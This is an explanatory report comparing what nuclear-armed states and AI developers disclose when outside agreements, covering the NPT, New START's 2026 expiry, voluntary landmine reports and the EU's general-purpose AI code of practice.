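# What states and firms disclose when they stay outside arms-control and AI safety agreements

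## Who counts as an outsider, and what is there to disclose?

Arms-control treaties limit or ban particular weapons, and many also require members to tell one another what they hold and where they keep it. Artificial intelligence has no such treaties, but in the 2020s governments and companies began writing codes and pledges under which the firms that build the most capable AI systems agree to test them for dangers and publish some of the results. In both fields, several of the most important states or firms stay out. India has never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia let the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces expire in February 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, declined to sign the European Union's code for AI developers.

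An outsider is a state or firm that a given agreement does not bind. The term is relative to that agreement, because almost every state or firm is bound by some other one. Disclosure is any information an actor releases about itself to the public, a rival or a regulator.

### Five ways of being outside

The simplest way to stay outside an agreement is never to join it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* names the five states outside it: North Korea, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan, which has existed only since 2011, has no nuclear weapons. The other four do,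 so the nearly universal treaty does not cover four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan have tested their weapons openly. Israel practises deliberate ambiguity, which means withholding facts about a capability so that rivals remain uncertain.

North Korea differs from the other three because it was once a member and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Arms-control treaties generally permit withdrawal. A member may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it states which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines, requires six months' notice, and five European members have recently withdrawn from it. The demining organisation MAG dates the exits of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to 27 December 2025, Finland's to 10 January 2026 and Poland's to 20 February 2026. Estonia (2025) told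 the remaining members that it had followed the treaty's rules, and cited worsening security in its region. Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT, but in late November 2026 it was still a member. Its parliament had registered exit bills, but the chairman of the parliamentary security committee said that the decision lay with the state's leadership, as Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) reported.

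States can also become outsiders when an agreement expires. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range ("strategic") nuclear forces, was set to last ten years and could be extended by at most five. The two sides extended it by the full five years, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The owners of the two largest arsenals became outsiders that day, although neither had withdrawn. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Kremlin dismissed the idea of an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen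 on 19 November 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Some actors sign only part of an agreement. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three, and notes that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI is therefore an insider for that chapter but an outsider for the other two, like Meta, which signed none of them.

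Finally, there may be no agreement to join. No treaty governs the military use of AI, so every state is an outsider in this weak sense. At the NPT's review conference in May 2026, the drafters dropped even a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and the conference then ended without adopting any text. There is also a gap in nuclear arms control, because New START never counted short-range, "non-strategic" warheads. Russia has about 1,794 of these, according to the estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date for the Federation of American Scientists.

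### Inside one obligation, outside another

The NPT shows why "outside" means little unless one specifies what a state is outside of. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. All five are full members. But in the treaty's text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, they promise only not to pass nuclear weapons on or help others get them, and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament. The treaty does not limit the size of their arsenals or require them to admit inspectors. Only members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

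China is the clearest case. It is a recognised nuclear power inside the NPT but has never belonged to any agreement limiting strategic arms, so its stockpile has had no numerical limit. That stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to somewhat over 600 warheads, according to US Defense Department figures in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. Whether such a build-up breaches the NPT's duty to negotiate in good faith is disputed. Kristensen and colleagues hold that all the nuclear-armed states are in conflict with the treaty's "objective and spirit". The word "spirit" matters because the duty sets no number that critics could compare a stockpile with.

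A developer that refuses the AI code is still subject to the EU's AI Act, the law that the code helps companies follow, and must show by some other means that it complies. Reuters (2025), reporting xAI's partial signature, said that companies that refuse give up the legal certainty that signatories enjoy. Membership therefore doesn't show who is bound, since China belongs to a treaty that does not limit it and Meta is still subject to the Act despite refusing the code.

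### What there is to disclose, and to whom

A state can disclose how many weapons it has, what types they are and where it keeps them. It can also announce tests, publish its doctrine on when it would use the weapons, and admit to accidents or losses. Governments publish doctrine quite readily because they want rivals to read it, but they are more reluctant to disclose locations and accidents.

A government's warhead total is ambiguous unless the government says whether it includes retired warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles, meaning they were held for use by the armed forces. Stockpiles exclude retired warheads, which are awaiting dismantlement but still largely intact. For Russia, including retired warheads raises the estimate from 4,400 to 5,420.

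Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains, as New START shows. The treaty's text, the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), sets a ceiling of 1,550 on the Russian warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. Russia promised to stay within that limit, but the text doesn't disclose how many warheads it actually deployed.

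A declaration is a formal statement of holdings, usually in a format that an agreement prescribes. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* records that Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads. The United States declared 1,420 for the same date. Without these declarations, someone who assumed that both sides had reached the ceiling of 1,550 would have overestimated Russia's total by one warhead and the US total by 130.

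The declared warhead total under New START was precise, but it counted units defined by the treaty. For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually mounted, but it counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Hans Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* breaks down the first totals, which came out in 2011. Russia's 1,537 warheads included 76 for bombers, which left 1,461 on missiles. The American figure of 1,800 included 144 for bombers. Fewer than half of those bombers had a nuclear mission, while perhaps 300 actual bomber weapons were stored at the bases and not counted.

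Beyond these totals, there was a third layer of data that only the two governments saw. They kept it in a shared database and notified each other of changes. The treaty let either side publish the totals and data on its own forces, but it barred both from publishing geographic coordinates, the unique identifiers of individual weapons and site diagrams unless they agreed otherwise. It did so because coordinates that help an inspector find a missile silo also help a military planner target it. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves restraint can also help a rival attack or compete.

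Kristensen complained that the public got "just six numbers", three for each country. Russia's deployed missiles and bombers had fallen from 630 in July 2009 to 521, but the published sheet did not show which missiles had gone.

In 2023, the United States began to treat disclosure to the public and disclosure to Russia differently. Russia suspended its participation in New START that February and stopped supplying data. The United States responded by withholding its own March update from Russia, but then published its nuclear weapons totals anyway, as ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. publishes nuclear weapons numbers as Russia ignores treaty obligations* reported. Russian officials could still read the published totals, but they lost access to the detailed data behind them.

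Regulators are the third audience. They hardly matter for the nuclear powers, which have no higher authority to report to, but they matter a great deal for AI companies, which may give a regulator documents they would never show a competitor.

### Declaring is not proving

Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not control. New START provided for two kinds, national technical means and inspections at bases. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses without needing the other side's consent for each observation. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's. At the bases, inspectors could confirm the declared number of warheads on a missile.

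Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so when Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, no American inspector had looked at a Russian missile for about two years. The figure may well have been accurate, but satellites can count silos and submarines far better than they can count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. According to NTI's summary of the State Department's later reports, the department had detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but said three years in a row that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

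Voluntary statements are also weaker because the state or firm making them can stop at any time. When Russia stopped supplying New START data in 2023, it was still a party to the treaty, and the United States called the suspension unlawful and took countermeasures. When France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer publish figures for its arsenal, it broke no agreement, because none required the figures. It also did not have to give three months' notice or a statement of extraordinary events, as a party withdrawing from New START would. A government can bind itself by a public promise if it intends to, but publishing a total one year does not commit it to anything the next.

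The same is true of a voluntary report, which a state files in a treaty's format even though the treaty does not bind it. Laos, which has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, told the treaty's members in June 2025 that it would file one, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025). If Laos never filed the report, it would have broken its word without violating any treaty.

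*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less transparent. This does not look much like what economic theory calls unravelling, in which the threat of bad publicity leads nearly everyone to disclose without a law requiring it. In unravelling, the audience takes silence as bad news, so those with good news disclose first, then those with middling news, and so on.

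### The same terms for AI

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. The computation that produces the model is called a training run. Its size, the training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations it took, usually abbreviated as FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is AI's closest equivalent to a warhead total, since it is a single figure that roughly indicates the scale of an effort. It is harder to check afterward, because an inspector can count warheads again next year, but once a training run ends, most of the evidence of its size is in the developer's own records.

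Developers also publish two sorts of document. A system card describes a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with building weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The card should give readers the evidence to judge whether the company has kept the promises in its framework. Unless a law or a code requires them, both documents are voluntary, and a company can rewrite or drop them much as France dropped its figures.

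The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Agreement | Status | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | In force; 191 members | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| New START (in force 2011) | Expired 5 February 2026; no successor | The United States and Russia, by lapse; China was never a party |
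| Mine Ban Treaty (in force 1999) | In force | China, Russia, the United States, India, Israel, Iran, Egypt and both Koreas never joined; Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left |
| EU code for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary; the AI Act applies regardless | Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed; xAI signed one chapter of three |
| Military AI | No treaty | Every state |

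## What do nuclear-armed states reveal about their arsenals?

No treaty has ever required a nuclear-armed state to publish the size of its whole stockpile. New START covered only deployed strategic warheads, and the text of the NPT does not require its five nuclear-armed members to report any numbers. Governments that have released totals did so voluntarily, and as of late 2026 none of the nine nuclear-armed states publishes a current one. The most recent official count of a complete stockpile is the United States' figure for September 2023.

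The table lists states roughly from most to least open. Its last column gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates of military stockpiles in January 2026.

| State | Last official warhead figure | What it still makes public | Estimated stockpile, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 in the stockpile (September 2023) | Doctrine, budgets, production milestones | 3,700 |
| United Kingdom | Ceiling of 260 (2021) | The ceiling, submarine numbers, patrol policy | 225 |
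| France | "Under 300" (2020) | Doctrine, missile types and programmes | 290 |
| Russia | 1,549 deployed, by treaty counting rules (September 2022); never a total | Doctrine, selected weapons tests | 4,400 |
| China | None | No-first-use policy, parades | 620 |
| India | None | Missile tests | 190 |
| Pakistan | None | Missile tests | 170 |
| North Korea | None | Weapons displays, stated ambitions | 60 |
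| Israel | None; does not acknowledge having weapons | Almost nothing | 90 |

Kristensen and Korda produce these estimates for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and also, with colleagues, for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, so matching numbers from the two organisations are not independent confirmation. A change from one year to the next may also reflect the analysts' reassessment rather than a change in the arsenal. The Russian estimate rose from 4,309 to 4,400 during 2025 largely because they reassessed how many warheads Russia assigns to its short-range forces. Their estimate of France's total inventory rose from 290 to 370 when they included as many as 80 retired warheads that they believe France has yet to dismantle.

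### The United States

In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy declassified the size of the American stockpile for every year from 1945 to 1994. The Obama administration released the figures for the remaining years in 2010 and put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026), a study for the British think tank BASIC, calls the historical detail in that release unprecedented.

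The government also began to disclose how many warheads it dismantled each year, and in 2014 it said that 2,500 retired warheads were still waiting to be dismantled. Without such figures, a shrinking stockpile is weak evidence that warheads have been destroyed, because a government can retire a warhead and keep it intact in storage.

The 2010 release included no commitment to annual updates. Each new number needed its own declassification decision, according to *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In March 2018 the first Trump administration approved the release of figures for September 2017, which showed 3,822 warheads in the stockpile and 354 dismantled. The Pentagon refused FAS's request for the next figure, and the series stopped in 2019.

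The Biden administration resumed disclosing the size of the US nuclear stockpile in October 2021, when it reported 3,750 warheads as of September 2020. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the next number at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022, but he gave only a percentage reduction since 1967. In 2023 the Departments of Defense and Energy twice refused FAS's requests for the 2021 and 2022 figures. The second refusal came on 6 June, the same day that US ambassador Bruce Turner addressed a session on nuclear transparency at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Turner had to use the 2020 figure, according to FAS's *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, which suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably led to the new secrecy.

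In 2024 the US administration relented and declassified its September 2023 figure of 3,748 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues, who track these releases, list no later ones. Their estimate of 3,700 starts from that figure and allows for warheads the United States has retired since then.

The refusals concealed more about dismantlement than about the size of the stockpile. The official totals on either side of the gap, for September 2020 and September 2023, differ by two warheads. Close observers had not learned much from the first release either, since the 5,113 warheads announced in 2010 were only 13 away from the estimate that FAS had already published with another group. But the dismantlement figures for 2018 to 2020, which the Biden administration released, showed that the United States was taking apart far fewer warheads than outsiders had assumed, only 184 in 2020. Analysts can estimate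 a total from a good baseline for some years, but they had no comparable way to track work inside a dismantlement plant.

The United States still publishes a great deal besides totals. In January 2025, its nuclear weapons agency announced that the new B61-12 bomb was "fully forward deployed", meaning that it had replaced older bombs at bases in Europe. The announcement left the bombs' exact locations unclear. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there are 100 to 120 of them at six or seven bases in five countries, or six if Britain has become a host again. Specialists are therefore unsure which allies host American bombs, even though the United States is the most open nuclear power.

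### Britain and France stop publishing

Britain disclosed in its 2010 defence review that it had fewer than 160 operationally available warheads and no more than 225 in all. It also said it would cut the total to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In March 2021 Boris Johnson's government raised the ceiling to 260 and announced that it would stop giving figures for the operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles.

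The government presented this as an extension of an existing policy of deliberate ambiguity. It argued that uncertainty complicates a potential aggressor's calculations and so makes a first strike less attractive. It also argued that the security and technological environment had worsened enough to justify more ambiguity. Ministers reaffirmed the policy in 2023, and a Labour government did so in 2025.

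The public learns much less from a ceiling than from a count. Britain could have 180 warheads or 259 and still be within its published ceiling. Kristensen and Korda think the stockpile stayed at about 225 while Britain was officially reducing it to meet an earlier ceiling of 180. They expect it to grow now, but add that any increase will be hard to confirm independently because Britain has stopped publishing warhead numbers.

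France followed on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced that it would build more warheads and said, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal" (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). In 2020, he had said that the arsenal was under 300 weapons. France's rivals now know that it will grow, but not by how much. Macron said the build-up was needed to keep the deterrent's "assured destructive power", and Flatoff places the speech against European doubts about whether the United States would still defend its allies. Neither point explains why the public should not know the total, and Flatoff quotes no separate argument for secrecy.

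The French government still publicises the quality of its weapons. In October 2025 the armed forces ministry announced that a new version of its submarine missile, the M51.3, had entered service, and parliamentary budget papers show that an older version remains in the arsenal. A government that relies on deterrence has good reason to publicise a missile that works, whether or not it discloses how many it has.

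### Does a published total do any harm?

Since the United States refused to disclose its nuclear stockpile total in 2019, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has argued that disclosure does no harm. The United States had published its totals for nine years, and FAS could identify no resulting disadvantage to the country or its allies. FAS adds that officials could hardly call the number inherently secret after repeatedly releasing the same type of number. They could say only that they did not want to release it "at this time".

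FAS also describes the harms of secrecy. Rivals who lack a figure tend to plan for the worst, and rumours that officials could have corrected with a number spread in domestic debate. American diplomats also lose their standing to criticise Russian and Chinese secrecy. FAS argues that the United States should publish even when its adversaries do not, because transparency is a norm worth upholding, partly for democratic reasons, and does not give them an advantage.

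The first part of this case is strong for the American total, because knowing that the United States has 3,748 warheads rather than 3,700 would not help anyone attack them. It is weaker for a small force such as Britain's. Britain usually has one armed submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, so an adversary who knew the number of deployed warheads would know roughly how many its defences would have to stop. That is a reason to withhold the deployed number, but a much weaker reason to withhold the total, since most of the warheads are ashore. Britain released both numbers for years without any known harm.

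The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hoped that openness would spread, but it mostly has not. Britain and France did release more after 2010, but FAS recorded in 2019 that Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had never disclosed the size of their arsenals, and none has done so since. FAS also warned that year that American secrecy would push Britain and France to reconsider their own openness. Both have now stopped such disclosures. The timing is consistent with the warning, but both governments cited foreign threats, and neither mentioned American secrecy.

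### Russia and the end of New START

Russia has never published its total number of nuclear warheads. Its only official warhead counts in recent years came from New START, so comparing its disclosures before and after the treaty ended is the closest thing to a test of what a binding agreement adds to disclosure.

While the treaty worked, the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, by the State Department's count. Notifications are short messages reporting, for instance, that a missile has moved to another base or that a bomber has left service. The two sides exchanged between five and six of them a day over the twelve years to early 2023. Each side could make up to 18 inspection visits a year, under rules so detailed that they allowed an inspector "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of interviews with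 former officials by the Council on Foreign Relations. The two governments also shared telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

This arrangement broke down in stages, beginning when inspections stopped in 2020. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, both sides stopped exchanging data, notifications and telemetry. According to the Arms Control Association, the last American declaration, for March 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. Neither government has released anything comparable since.

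New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 cut off very little information, because the United States and Russia were already sharing almost none. It ended the legal limit, the American claim that Russia owed the United States the missing data, the joint commission in which the two sides had settled disputes, and their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. CFR's interviewer, Erin Dumbacher, points out that if an early-warning satellite stops working, analysts who can no longer rely on that promise may suspect that an attack has begun.

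The three years without declarations had already made Russian deployments harder to estimate. The State Department saw no Russian breakout, but its report for 2024 said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that Russia has about 1,596 warheads on its long-range missiles alone, above the old ceiling of 1,550 for missiles and bombers together. A slightly wrong assumption about how many warheads each missile carries would account for the excess of about 3 per cent, so the estimate does not establish a breach. Kristensen and Korda also assume that Russian deployments remain close to the numbers reported under the treaty, so their estimate for 2026 still depends on declarations that ended in 2022.

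Such uncertainty will probably grow. Michael Elliott, who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates will widen from a narrow figure to a range, and that commanders facing a wide range will ask for more weapons. FAS estimates that Russia could put roughly 400 more warheads on its existing land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 on its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea, but loading the submarines would take months and the land-based missiles longer. The treaty would have required each side to declare such increases in the next six-monthly update.

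Since New START expired, there have been informal statements about limits but no data. Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year did not include verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February 2026 that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. That condition depends on American numbers that Washington no longer sends to Moscow. Liang also describes talks in Abu Dhabi, confirmed by the Kremlin's spokesman, about a six-month informal understanding. Nothing came of them, and neither government has announced an exchange of warhead data since. The two countries still warn each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The dialogue that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen in November may eventually produce something more.

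Outside the treaty, Russia discloses what it wants others to notice. In November 2024 it published a revised nuclear doctrine that appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. In October 2025 it announced that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The missile had previously suffered several catastrophic failures. Belarusian president Alexander Lukashenko has said that Russia keeps dozens of nuclear weapons in Belarus. Satellite images show a depot there with fences and security features typical of nuclear storage, but Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of warheads as of January 2026.

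The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile was about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more likely. The difference of 200 warheads is almost as large as Britain's entire arsenal, and Russia could resolve it by publishing its total.

### China

China has never said how many warheads it has, but it does publish its intentions. It says it aims to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, and in a November 2025 white paper it repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. It displayed several nuclear-capable systems for the first time at the Victory Day parade in Beijing in September 2025, including a new submarine-launched missile and a missile carried by bombers. That year it also revealed details of the submarines that form the sea-based part of its force.

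Neither the pledge nor the parade indicates how many warheads China has. Beijing decides what "minimum" means, and the word has covered both an arsenal of a few hundred warheads and one that Kristensen and Korda now put at 620 and expect to grow for another decade. Their estimate depends heavily on things China does not disclose. They assign 150 warheads to the 320 launchers in China's new silo fields. If every silo held a missile with one warhead, the total would rise by 170 to nearly 800. The US Defense Department says that China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but no public evidence shows whether the missiles in them carry nuclear warheads.

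China officially says it stays out of negotiations because its arsenal is smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February 2026 that those two countries had "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce first, according to Liang. This is a reasonable argument against accepting equal limits, but a weaker one against publishing a total, since a Chinese figure of 620 beside an American 3,700 would support Shen's point. The refusal to publish makes more sense if China fears that releasing one number would lead to demands for more, or if it wants rivals to remain unsure how far its build-up has gone.

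China used to disclose more about its civilian plutonium. Several states send the International Atomic Energy Agency a yearly declaration of their stocks of this material, which can also be used in weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all reported their stocks for the end of 2024. China's last declaration covered the end of 2016, when it held about 40 kilograms, according to an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter.

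### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each announced their nuclear tests in 1998 but have since said little about the size of their arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues say that estimates of both arsenals are especially uncertain because Western governments do not publish figures for them either. For China, outside analysts can compare their estimates with the Pentagon's annual report. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every year, but the lists are not public and do not cover warheads.

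The public gets news of missile tests, mostly successful ones. In March 2024, India's defence ministry announced that it had tested its Agni-V missile with technology for carrying several warheads. Pakistan's military announced tests of its own multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, in 2017 and 2023. Unconfirmed reports of a failed launch in August 2025 came from other sources. A reader who relied on official announcements would therefore think these programmes are more reliable than they are.

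Officials sometimes disclose policy by accident, or seem to. After Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis. Reuters also quoted Asif as saying that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact. Whether or not he meant to be ambiguous, Saudi Arabia's rivals now have to consider that the pact might cover nuclear weapons, even though Pakistan has not committed itself to that.

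Kristensen and Korda estimate that India has 190 warheads and Pakistan has 170. They think India may have begun to send about a dozen of its warheads to sea on a submarine, but describe this as considerably uncertain. India has not said whether it has stopped storing warheads apart from their missiles. Stopping would be a larger change than adding a few warheads, because it would shorten the time between an order and a launch.

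### North Korea

North Korea talks about its nuclear weapons more than any other state but does not disclose how many it has. Kim Jong Un has promised to expand the arsenal "exponentially", and state media publish photographs of new missiles, such as the Hwasong-20, a large intercontinental missile unveiled in 2025. FAS observed in 2023 that North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state whose transparency was in some sense increasing, since each display gives analysts something to measure.

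North Korea's public displays of weapons are weak evidence of what its arsenal can do. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have successfully tested part of a system for carrying several warheads on one missile, but South Korean officials said the test had failed. North Korea has also displayed five types of intercontinental missiles, but Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that it has produced a working warhead for them.

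North Korea reportedly declared a stock of 37 kilograms of plutonium during disarmament talks in June 2008. Two years later it revealed a uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Highly enriched uranium can also be used to make bombs, so the plutonium figure became a poor guide to the country's arsenal. Independent estimates of its enriched uranium now range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. Kristensen and Korda conclude that North Korea has enough material for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60.

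### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. In April 1963, President John F. Kennedy questioned Shimon Peres, then Israel's deputy defence minister, at the White House. Peres replied that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, and Israeli governments have repeated that statement ever since.

The meaning of Israel's promise not to introduce nuclear weapons depends on the word "introduce". In 1968 American officials tried to find out what Israel meant by it. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, argued that a state had not introduced a weapon it had neither tested nor made public. By that definition, Israel could keep its promise while building a bomb, as long as the bomb remained secret and untested. In September 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reached a private understanding, which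 historians have pieced together from declassified American papers. Israel would not test or declare its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. American visits to the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, ended at about the same time.

Israel kept its policy of not acknowledging its nuclear weapons even after a major leak. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs and a description of the plant to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Few people abroad have since doubted that the weapons exist, so the policy no longer keeps their existence secret. But it spares Israel's neighbours an open challenge that they might feel bound to answer, and it spares the US government a public argument about an ally outside the NPT.

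Israel's secrecy also makes the size of its arsenal very uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but they put the arsenal at about 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them and on American intelligence estimates. In 2025, satellite images showed intensified construction at Dimona. Israel has not disclosed its purpose, which may be to replace the reactor that started up in the early 1960s or to build some other plant.

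### What became of transparency at the 2026 review conference

The five recognised nuclear powers have to answer to the NPT's review conferences, at least in principle, while Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea do not. Hartwell (2026), in *Reporting Practices in the NPT*, explains that the treaty has no mechanism for judging whether the five are disarming, so national reports have become the main way to assess this. In 2010 the treaty's members called on the five to report and encouraged them to agree on a standard form. A group of non-nuclear members that included Japan and Australia drafted one, with entries for warheads, delivery systems and dismantlement. In 2014 the five adopted their own framework, which sets common headings but lets each government decide what to put under them.

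Hartwell finds that all five reports from 2022 followed the same outline, but some gave quantities and historical accounts while others gave general statements of policy. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published proposed conference wording that supports better reporting, on the grounds that "robust reporting" has to provide accountability where no specific mechanism for it exists.

The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, came closer to improving disclosure than its failure suggests. An early draft of the final document expressed regret over the suspension of New START, called on the United States and Russia to keep to its limits voluntarily, and listed data-exchange agreements among the steps nuclear powers should take. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed all of this from the draft of 21 May. But that draft added a proposal that each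 of the five would face a separate session on its national report at future review conferences, before the full membership, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions in advance. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, judged this the most concrete element in the text and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept such a mechanism.

The proposal was weakened within a day. Rauf (2026), a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared the last drafts in *The Bomb Wins Again* and found that the version of 22 May had moved the discussions from open sessions to private ones. A demand for "equal" transparency from the five nuclear powers had also gone. The word "equal" would have mattered most to China, which has disclosed the least of the five. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the weakening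 to the nuclear powers together, which removed even mild requests that they be more open.

The conference failed over Iran's nuclear programme, not transparency. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about the programme, and Viet never put the document forward for adoption. Viet then tried to save the procedural part, on strengthening the review process, as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The five nuclear-weapon states can therefore still report as much or as little as they like, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

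On 21 May, the day before the collapse, the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement urging all five nuclear powers to hold talks that would "promote mutual transparency". Britain had stopped publishing figures on its arsenal five years earlier, and France eleven weeks earlier. The latest American figure was more than two and a half years old.

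## What do states outside a treaty disclose voluntarily?

Unlike the nuclear powers, members of the Mine Ban Treaty must declare what they hold in a common format. They send the United Nations a yearly report on their anti-personnel mines, and states outside the treaty may file the same report voluntarily. Researchers can therefore see what outsiders disclose when a reporting format already exists.

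One would expect a state outside a treaty to disclose information if doing so has few drawbacks, if a rival discloses the same information in return, or if the state is preparing to join. Landmine reports are a good test of the first and third conditions. The evidence on disclosure between rivals comes mostly from arrangements covering nuclear sites, missile tests and arms sales.

### Voluntary landmine reports

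A new member of the Mine Ban Treaty must submit its first report within 180 days. After that, it reports by 30 April each year on the previous calendar year, with separate forms for stockpiled mines, mines kept for training and mines destroyed. A member with nothing new to report can send just a cover page, according to the United Nations' *List of the Reports on Transparency Measures* (2004).

At least ten states have filed reports while outside the treaty. Cameroon, Gambia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sri Lanka later joined, but Morocco, Azerbaijan, Laos and Mongolia have not. When Morocco filed its first report in 2006, Steve Goose, in *Statement on Transparency Reporting and Exchange of Information*, called such reports "an important indicator of a state's commitment" to eradicating the mines. Goose was speaking for Human Rights Watch, which helped found the International Campaign to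 Ban Landmines.

Morocco had filed 14 voluntary reports by November 2021, according to *Status of Mine Ban Treaty Transparency Reporting* (2021) from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaign's research arm. Azerbaijan had filed two, the last in 2009, while Mongolia had filed one in 2007 and Laos one in 2011. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's status list for December 2025 shows a report for 2024 from only one of the 31 non-members it covers, Morocco.

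Fifteen of those 31 states had voted that year for the UN General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty. Voting is even easier than reporting, and it can mean very little. Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022 while its army has kept laying mines, as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) documents.

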